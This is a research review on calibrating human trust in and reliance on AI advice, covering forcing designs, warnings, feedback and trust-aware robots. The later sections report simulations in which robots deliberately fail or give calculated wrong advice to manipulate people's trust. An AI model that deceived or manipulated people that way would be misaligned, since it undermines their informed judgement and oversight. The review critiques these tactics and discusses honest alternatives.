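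*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* gives an example of this tradeoff. People who saw a language model's explanations agreed with 84.2% of the AI's right answers and recovered from 16.2% of its wrong ones, compared with 75.8% and 37.5% for people who saw the AI's probabilities. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the two. By the formula, showing the probabilities would be better only if the AI were right less than about 72% of the time.

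*Beyond Recommender* (2024) found a similar tradeoff when an AI played devil's advocate instead of recommending an answer. People accepted fewer errors but missed more good advice, whether the AI performed well or badly.

Even measures meant to separate how well people rely on AI from how much they rely on it can mix the two. Schoeffer and colleagues propose a score that runs from 0, for the lowest accuracy possible given the share of advice a person follows, to 1, for the highest. Suppose an AI is right on 70% of two-choice questions, and a person can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones. If they follow it 70% of the time and otherwise choose the other answer, they score 0.3. If they follow it only 30% of the time, they score 0.7, even though they are no better at telling right answers from wrong ones and their accuracy has fallen from 58% to 42%.

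### Answering first, waiting or asking

Cognitive forcing means interrupting a quick judgement at the moment of decision so that the person has to think. The idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" serve this purpose. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, brought it to AI advice. They suspected that people rarely weigh each suggestion and its explanation, and instead form a general opinion of the AI and follow it accordingly. They tested three ways of breaking this habit:

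- **Answer first.** The person commits to an answer, then sees the AI's suggestion and can change their mind. If the two differ, the person has a reason to look at the explanation.
- **Wait.** A message saying that the AI is processing the image stays up for 30 seconds, long enough for the person to form their own view and then check the suggestion against it.
- **Ask.** The suggestion appears only if the person clicks a button. Unrequested advice can provoke resistance, and someone who has chosen to see it may read it more carefully.

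The 199 participants, recruited online, looked at pictures of meals. They had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it with something similar in flavour but lower in carbohydrate. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. The study compared the three forcing designs with a condition without AI and two ordinary AI designs. Both ordinary designs showed the suggestion and explanation immediately, and one also showed the AI's confidence whenever it was low. Each participant completed two blocks of 12 scored meals, with a different condition in each block.

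The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient. The last row follows from the two above it and is not in the paper.

| | No AI | Ordinary AI | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |
| Right, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Right when the AI was right | 40% | 72% | 67% |

Forcing made people much better at resisting the AI's errors, but on the meals where the AI was wrong, they still did worse than people who had no AI. Total accuracy did not change significantly. The 19-point gain applied to only a quarter of the meals, and a loss of about five points on the other three quarters cancelled most of it. If the gain and loss were the same with an AI that was right 90% of the time, forcing would lower total accuracy by about 2.6 points.

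Everyone would also have done better by accepting every suggestion, which would have given 75%. Participants lost more by ignoring right suggestions than by following wrong ones, even though this experiment is a standard reference on overreliance.

According to the abstract, people gave the least favourable ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. On average, though, people rated the forcing designs as significantly more complex but didn't trust or like them significantly less. The stronger evidence is a correlation: people handled the AI's errors best in the conditions they trusted and liked least. Some dislike is to be expected, since an analysis of more than 100 studies, cited in Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, found that people prefer to avoid mental effort across a wide range of tasks.

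Buçinca and colleagues also report that forcing mostly helped people with a high "need for cognition", meaning people who enjoy effortful thinking. This holds for getting the whole replacement right when the AI was wrong, which rose from 2% to 11% in this group and from 3% to 6% among the others. But the two groups gained about the same on finding the ingredient, 21 and 17 points. Only the people who enjoy effortful thinking trusted and liked the forcing designs significantly less.

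The waiting design added about six minutes to a block of 12 meals, in a study that took 15 minutes on average. The results of the three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the button may be worth trying before the waiting design. The experiment lasted a single session, so it doesn't show whether people would keep thinking after weeks of clicking the same button.

Forcing has not always worked. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study with 373 participants in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced into psychiatric judgements of violence risk, particularly among people low in need for cognition. Deliberately incomplete explanations worked better in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*. They reduced overreliance on wrong suggestions in two studies, one with 264 people looking for the shortest path through a network and one with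 210 people correcting spelling and grammar.

### Warnings and friction with language models

Warnings are easy to add, and many chatbots already carry one. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared a warning with a stronger kind of friction. The researchers had 400 online workers answer two hard law-school admission questions and estimate the number of beans in two jars, then see advice from GPT-4o and answer again. They chose the advice so that about half of it was good and half bad.

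One group saw a reminder under every answer to verify the information. Another got reasoning that implied an answer without stating it, so they had to work out the recommendation. These are the results for the law-school questions:

| | Plain advice | Warning | Answer only implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to right advice | 66% | 71% | 58% |
| Kept their own answer against wrong advice | 44% | 56% | 63% |

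The implied answer looks like a move along the curve, since people rejected more wrong advice and apparently more right advice too, though the second change could be chance. The drop in use of good advice was clearer on the jars. If any movement towards the advice counts as reliance, people given the implied answer resisted unhelpful advice 43% of the time, compared with 15% for people who got the advice plainly, but used helpful advice only 67% of the time, compared with 91%. Relative to the time they took on their first estimate, they also spent nearly twice as long on the advice. Bo and colleagues suggest that some people didn't think the advice was worth the trouble of doing the sums.

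The warning seems to have done better, since people followed more right advice and rejected more wrong advice, with little extra time. We would expect this pattern from an intervention that raises the curve. Bo and colleagues divided the rate of following right advice by the rate of following wrong advice, and this ratio rose from 1.17 to 1.62 (p = 0.04). But they tested the ratio 12 times, across three interventions and several definitions of reliance, and this was the only significant result. The warning didn't improve the ratio on the jar task, and no intervention significantly changed accuracy on either task.

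In a later trial, a warning had no detectable effect. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, gave 186 medical students three cases, each with two possible diagnoses. After the students chose one, they read an argument for the other, supposedly from ChatGPT. Students who saw the warning "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info" changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time, compared with 15.3% for those who didn't see it. The confidence interval for the difference includes fairly large effects in either direction.

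Kıyak and colleagues think that the students already trusted ChatGPT so little that a warning couldn't lower their trust further. This would help explain why the two trials differ. Without a warning, Bo's participants accepted 56% of the wrong advice, so there was plenty of overreliance to reduce.

Kıyak and colleagues also conclude that the students underweighted the advice, because the average advice weight was 0.15, compared with 0.30 in earlier research. With only two options, though, a student can either ignore the advice or adopt it, so the average weight is the share who switched. The cases were also ambiguous by design, so keeping the first diagnosis might have been no worse than switching, and the trial can't show whether the warning made anyone reject correct advice.

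Neither trial tested whether a warning keeps working over time. Bo and colleagues expect people to stop noticing a warning that never changes, as hospital staff learn to ignore alarms that go off too often. TechRepublic's *AI Chatbot Warnings May Not Stop Hallucinations, Researchers Say* (2026) reports that a June 2026 research review also found that warning labels may be a weak safeguard.

Many experiments ask participants for their own answer before showing them the AI's advice, so that researchers can measure the advice's influence. This is an unintended forcing procedure, because answering first makes people think, as Bo and colleagues point out. People who go straight to a chatbot may therefore accept more errors than participants in these studies do.

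*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) may show a benefit of answering before consulting the AI. In the study, 46 physicians gave 736 responses, each consisting of their own answer and then a final answer with help from a language model. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, and changes for the better outnumbered changes for the worse by nearly five to one. No group used the model from the start, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from answering alone first.

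The physicians also judged whether each source the model cited supported its answer. Answers with at least one supporting source were right significantly more often, so checking sources could help tell good answers from bad. But this check too lacked a comparison group, and it probably took time that a busy physician might not have.

### Training people to expect errors

Training should in principle take less effort than friction, because people go through it once instead of at every decision. But it is hard to get them to apply what they learned when it matters. In medicine, according to Buçinca and colleagues, interventions at the moment of diagnosis have improved accuracy more than teaching doctors about the mistakes people tend to make.

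General knowledge of AI doesn't make people immune to its errors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. They worked on six invented cases and could consult GPT-4o. The researchers planted serious errors in its suggestions for a randomly chosen half of the physicians, and this group scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. About 70% of participants in both groups chose to consult it. The course may still have helped, but the trial couldn't test this because it included no untrained physicians.

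Teaching people about a particular system's faults might work better, but the lesson has to be specific enough to use. Li and colleagues warned people about an overconfident AI, but the warning did little good because people still didn't know which answers to doubt. A lesson such as "it misreads photographs taken at night" would at least identify the cases to check. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Rieger and colleagues in which explaining an AI's weaknesses improved joint performance at controlling a changing system.

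### Learning from feedback

People who work with the same AI for months may learn its weaknesses without formal training, provided they find out when it was wrong. Berger and colleagues argue that researchers have mostly overlooked this kind of learning. They re-examined the 74 studies in the 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. The typical study had one session and no practice, and the median number of cases was 30. Only 10 studies had a condition in which participants learned the right answer after each case.

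Berger and colleagues then compared results with and without such feedback. As before, a positive g means that the team did better than either the person or the AI alone.

| | Number of results | Hedges' g | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Feedback | 98 | +0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| Explanations without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
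| Explanations with feedback | 24 | +0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

Their interpretation of the last two rows is plausible. An AI's explanation gives people something to examine, but they need feedback to learn which kinds of explanation go with right answers. Without feedback, explanations may just make the AI more convincing. Feedback made no clear difference in studies where the AI gave no explanations.

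Press coverage has overstated the evidence. The paper has since appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, and idw's *Human learning is an underestimated factor in the success of human–AI teams* (2026) reports that teams with feedback and explanations "tended to outperform" the better partner. The estimate behind that claim comes from 24 results in at most ten studies, and its interval includes zero. The best-supported finding in the table is that teams with explanations but no feedback did worse than the better partner.

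None of the 74 studies assigned feedback at random, so those that offered it may have differed in other ways. Berger and colleagues found that the direction of the results held when they checked the other study features Vaccaro and colleagues had considered, but they still ask for proper experiments. The speed-dating experiments by Ahn and colleagues, which varied both feedback and explanations, were less encouraging because feedback increased reliance more than accuracy.

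Feedback can also improve a team's score without making anyone better at spotting errors. A person who learns only that the AI is the better judge can accept all its answers and bring the team up to the AI's level, a g of zero. This helps, but it moves the team along the curve rather than raising the curve. In the three studies where Berger and colleagues could follow people case by case, participants learned to align with a better-performing AI when they had informative signals to learn from. Evidence that feedback raises the curve would have to show teams scoring clearly above the better partner.

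Learning where an AI fails takes longer than learning how good it is overall. The AI in the last section was right on 90% of easier cases and 60% of harder ones, so a person who is right on 70% of both should stop following it on the harder cases. But after 30 cases with full feedback, only 15 of them hard, there is about a 22% chance that the AI has done better than the person on the hard ones, which would wrongly suggest that they should keep following it there. After 200 cases, that chance is about 6%. A typical experiment may therefore be too short for participants to learn much about where the AI fails, even if it gives them feedback.

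People at work see far more cases, but their feedback is often late, unreliable or missing, which makes learning harder, as Berger and colleagues note. Feedback can also be one-sided. A recruiter who follows an AI's advice to reject a candidate never finds out how that person would have done, so even after years the recruiter may know a lot about the bad hires the AI recommended but nothing about the good candidates it advised rejecting.

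## Machines that adjust a person's trust during the work

Some researchers have designed machines that estimate a person's trust during the work and act on the estimate, rather than giving warnings or training at fixed times whether or not the person needs them. A robot might start with easy jobs when its supervisor seems nervous, or a program might show a warning only to someone who is relying on it too much.

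### Estimating trust from what people do

A machine can record whether people step in or let it work, but it can't observe their trust. In *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava (2024) had students supervise a simulated robot that collected objects from shelves. They fitted a model in which a person's trust is either high or low at any moment. When obstacles made an object hard to reach, people let the robot go ahead an estimated 94% of the time if their trust was high and 43% if it was low.

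The robot can use these figures to infer a person's trust from their behaviour. Suppose it starts with an 82% chance that trust is high, the study's estimate for the start of the task.

1. The robot reaches for a hard object and the person lets it. Trusting people do this more often, so by Bayes' rule the chance that trust is high rises to 91%.
2. The robot fails. In the model, a failure on a hard object turns high trust into low trust about a third of the time, so the chance falls to 62%.

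If the person had stepped in at the first step, the chance would have dropped to 32% immediately.

The researchers used this model in a partially observable Markov decision process to choose the robot's actions. The process is "partially observable" because the robot can't observe the person's trust directly and can only estimate it as a probability. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action, so the robot doesn't need to store the whole history. Each outcome adds or subtracts points, and an algorithm calculates which action leads to the highest expected total over the whole task. An action that earns few points now can still be the best choice if it gives information about the person's trust or changes it usefully.

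It is debatable whether the hidden state is trust. Mangalindan and colleagues' estimates rose with the students' own trust ratings. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) fitted a similar model to people working with a robot that apologised for, explained or denied its failures, and also found the hidden state consistent with people's ratings. But the hidden state in such a model is whatever best predicts when people step in, which is closer to reliance than to an attitude. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2025) tried to infer people's trust in an AI adviser from their interactions with it, but couldn't accurately predict when trust was very low or very high.

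### Why the robot moved the bottles first

Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018), in *Planning with Trust for Human-Robot Collaboration*, applied the method to a robot arm that cleared three water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. Each time the arm moved towards an object, the person could let it continue or step in and move the object themselves. The team scored these points:

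| | Bottle | Can | Glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot succeeds | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Robot fails | 0 | −4 | −9 |
| Person steps in | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With these points, a person should leave the glass to the robot only if they think its chance of success is above 75%, and the can only if they think it is above 67%. Letting the robot try a bottle risks nothing, so even a distrustful person has little reason to stop it, and each success raises their trust. The algorithm's plan was therefore to move the bottles first, then the can, and the glass last.

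Chen and colleagues compared this robot with one that ignored trust and went for the most valuable objects first, starting with the glass. Both robots always succeeded, though participants didn't know they would. The 201 online participants watched videos of the arm, and another 20 people worked with a real one.

| Effect of planning with trust | Online | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Interventions on the can | 54% fewer | 100% fewer |
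| Interventions on the glass | 31% fewer | 71% fewer |
| Difference in team score | p = 0.006 | p = 0.004 |

With ten people per group, the 71% drop for the real robot means that two people stopped it from taking the glass instead of seven.

Average trust over the task didn't differ significantly between the groups. Having already seen several successes by the time the robot reached for the glass seems to be what mattered.

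These experiments don't show that estimating each person's trust was useful. A robot that always moved the safest objects first would probably have used much the same order, and Chen and colleagues didn't test one. The experiments also couldn't show any harm from overtrust, because the robot never failed. Every intervention was therefore a mistake, and complete trust was best.

### Failing on purpose

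The claim that maximising trust differs from maximising performance is based on simulations. In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, an extended version of the paper, Chen and colleagues simulated a robot that dropped the glass 90% of the time. Letting this robot move the glass loses 7.8 points on average, so the person should step in. They also let the robot fail deliberately with any object, and cut the reward for moving a bottle to 0.3 points.

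In the plan that maximised the team's score, the robot started with the can to test the person's trust. If the person stepped in, their trust was probably already low, and the robot did not need to reduce it. If the person let it continue, the robot deliberately failed with the bottles so that the person would be more likely to stop it when it reached for the glass.

This tactic sacrifices much less reward when bottles are worth fewer points. Failing with all three bottles loses 0.9 points, so the tactic is worthwhile if it makes the person at least 12 percentage points less likely to leave the glass to the robot. At the original reward of one point per bottle, the reduction would have to be at least 38 percentage points.

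Chen and colleagues compared this plan with one that maximised trust. The trust-maximising robot began with the glass, because people were most likely to step in at the start and so wouldn't see it fail. Over 10,000 simulated runs of each plan, the trust-maximising robot averaged −1.67 points, compared with −1.33 for the score-maximising robot.

So the two goals can conflict, but this is weak evidence about how much that matters in practice. The difference is statistically significant mainly because there were so many runs. Scores varied so much between runs that an experiment would need about 2,700 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference this small. The model of how trust falls after a failure came from human data, but nobody in the study worked with a robot that failed on purpose.

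The model also treats trust as a single number that covers every object. This robot was good with bottles and bad with the glass, so no single level of trust suits both. If the robot dropped bottles, people might take over the glass, but they would also wrongly conclude that it handles bottles badly. People need to discriminate between the objects so that they know which one to take over.

### Prompting people who rely too much

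Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, tested a simpler approach with people. They reasoned that someone who leaves a task to a machine probably expects it to do better than they would. The person is overtrusting the machine if they leave it a task that it does worse than they would, and undertrusting it if they do the task by hand when the machine is better. A program can therefore detect either problem without the person having to report their trust, provided it has information on whether the person or the machine is better at the task.

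Participants flew a simulated drone along a road and chose at each checkpoint whether to look for potholes themselves or leave it to the drone. The drone was right 90% of the time in good weather. After a storm began, it was right only 50% of the time, while people working by hand were right about 88% of the time. An indicator always showed the drone's current reliability. During the storm, participants in four of the five groups also got a cue if they chose the drone after relying on it at at least one of the previous two checkpoints.

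| Cue | By hand, good weather | By hand, storm | Accuracy, storm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 22% | 60% |
| Warning sign | 11% | 37% | 62% |
| Falling tone | 20% | 42% | 65% |
| Written message | 17% | 63% | 72% |
| Cartoon drone | 20% | 37% | 62% |

All four groups with cues worked by hand significantly more often in the storm. The group without cues didn't, even though the indicator showed them that the drone had got worse. The written message, "This choice might not be a good idea", had the largest effect. People who saw it were also significantly better at telling potholes from clean road than those who got no cue, but the differences in accuracy between the groups could be due to chance (p = 0.18).

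Relying less on the drone is enough to explain the higher accuracy. If people are right 88% of the time by hand and the drone is right 50% of the time, working by hand on 22% of checkpoints gives an accuracy of 58%, and working by hand on 63% gives 74%. Both figures are close to the actual results. The message therefore seems to have worked by lowering reliance at the right time, without people having to recognise which of the drone's answers were wrong.

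The results cover only the 116 people who inspected enough checkpoints; another 78 steered the drone off course and ran out of time. The program also relied on the researchers knowing when the drone was worse than a person, because they had set its reliability. Real systems may lack this information, and a system that had it might do better to hand the inspection to the person. The experiment didn't test cues for undertrust.

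### Adapting explanations to reported trust

Srinivasan and Thomason tested interventions to reduce two problems: people accepting an AI's wrong advice when their trust is high, and rejecting its right advice when their trust is low. The participants were laypeople answering science questions and doctors diagnosing invented patients. Each worked through 30 cases with a simulated AI, learned the right answer after each case, and then rated their trust from 0 to 10. Without any intervention, doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its right diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% when it was higher.

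When trust was 4 or lower, the AI added an explanation supporting its answer. In a separate experiment, when trust was above 8, it gave reasons why its answer might be wrong. The ranges below cover the doctors, laypeople with a well-calibrated AI, and laypeople with an overconfident AI.

| | Support at low trust | Counter-arguments at high trust |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly rejecting the AI's answer | down 13–31% | n/a |
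| Wrongly accepting the AI's answer | n/a | down 10–23% |
| Accuracy | up 10–19% | up 8–20% |

Always showing the explanations helped less, and always showing supporting explanations made the doctors less accurate. The two adaptive interventions worked better together than either did alone. Srinivasan and Thomason report that their findings also held with a real language model.

These gains apply only to moments of low or high trust when the person and the AI initially disagreed. Across all disagreements, the gains were generally smaller. The comparison is also less reliable than a fully randomised one, because an explanation can change a person's trust in later cases, so the low-trust moments in one group may come from different kinds of people than those in another. The 15 seconds people had to wait before answering may also account for part of the benefit of supporting explanations. In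 a separate test, a 10-second pause alone reduced overreliance when trust was high.

In effect, the system treated ratings from 5 to 8 as acceptable, whether the AI was right 71% of the time or 64%. The study therefore can't show whether the acceptable range should change with the AI's reliability. *CRiDiT* (2026), a platform for testing such systems, takes reliability into account. It subtracts an estimate of the system's trustworthiness from an estimate of the person's trust, and triggers a warning if the difference is too large in either direction.

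### When the machine has the wrong model of the person

A robot that plans around trust also needs to predict what people do when they don't trust it. Guo, Shi and Yang (2021), in *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, showed that what the robot assumes about this can lead it to manipulate people. In their simulation, a robot scouted 15 sites and advised a person whether to put on protective gear before entering each one. The study compared two assumptions about people with low trust: "disuse", in which they ignore the advice and decide for themselves, and "reverse psychology", in which they do the opposite of what the robot advises.

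Suppose a person follows the robot's advice a third of the time and otherwise does the opposite. Good advice then leads to the right action a third of the time, and bad advice leads to it two thirds of the time. Bad advice also lowers trust further, which makes the person more likely to do the opposite next time. A robot that assumed this reverse psychology and maximised only the mission score therefore gave distrustful people advice it had calculated to be wrong. Giving wrong advice had no such benefit under the disuse assumption.

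The table shows average scores when trust starts low and the robot is good at detecting threats. Scores closer to zero are better.

| | Person does the opposite | Person ignores the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Robot assumes the opposite | −768 | −809 |
| Robot assumes disuse | −878 | −711 |

Manipulation gains 110 points if the robot is right that the person will do the opposite of its advice, and loses 98 if it is wrong. To discourage manipulation, Guo, Shi and Yang gave the robot extra points for advice that raised trust, especially early on. With people who did the opposite, this lowered the score from −768 to −833 when trust started low, but only from −798 to −801 when it started high. The study has no data on how often people do the opposite of a robot's advice, so it's unclear how often a robot would benefit from manipulation.

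Some evidence suggests that teams do worse when a machine has the wrong model of its human partner. The *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) describes trials in which a robot planned using either a correct or an incorrect assumption about its partner's attitude to risk. Teams earned less reward and completed fewer tasks when the assumption was wrong, both in simulations and with real people.

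### Deception and its alternatives

One objection to deliberate failure is that it deceives the person. Chen and colleagues' model depends on the assumption that people don't expect the robot to deceive them. If people found out that some failures were staged, they would have less reason to learn from real ones. Telling them in advance would remove much of the deception, but it would probably also weaken the staged failures' effect on trust.

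The objection may also apply to moving the bottles first. The robot really did move them safely, but that is weak evidence that it can handle a wine glass. If it were bad with glasses, the same order would encourage people to trust it when they shouldn't.

Chen and colleagues defend deliberate failure on the grounds that their arm couldn't speak and that people may ignore warnings about a machine that has worked well for a long time, as Tesla drivers do when they take their hands off the wheel despite being told not to. But an arm that can't speak could still stop in front of the glass and wait. If the person then moved the glass and left everything else to the robot, the team would score up to 2.9 points in the simulated task, compared with the −1.33 that the robot averaged when it could fail deliberately.

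Mangalindan and colleagues tested a robot that could hand the risky step to a person. The team earned 3 points when the robot collected an object, 1 when it asked for help and none when the person interrupted it. The team lost 4 points when the robot failed. The robot succeeded with 75% of hard objects, so trying to collect one earned about 1.2 points on average if the person's trust was high and 0.5 if it was low. The best plan was therefore to ask for help with hard objects when trust seemed low.

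Eighteen people worked with this robot and with one that never asked for help. The median score was 84 with the robot that asked and 69 with the other, and people also reported more trust in the robot that asked (p = 0.03). Some of the 15-point gap may be luck, since the averages calculated from the model's figures are about 76 without asking and at most 79 with it. The experiment also didn't include a robot that always asked for help with hard objects, so the benefit may have come from asking rather than from estimating trust. Because this robot asked only when trust was low, it didn't protect people who trusted it too much.

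Another honest option is to tell people what the machine does well and badly. In *Beyond Predictions* (2025), both this and showing the AI's confidence helped people judge when to trust its predictions. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) argues that in high-stakes work, knowing when to trust the AI matters more than how much people trust it on average.

*Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* (2026) proposes that robots monitor trust and adapt to it, but only to keep it high enough for the team to do its work. It also proposes varying the robot's autonomy so that people can take responsibility for decisions that involve value judgements.
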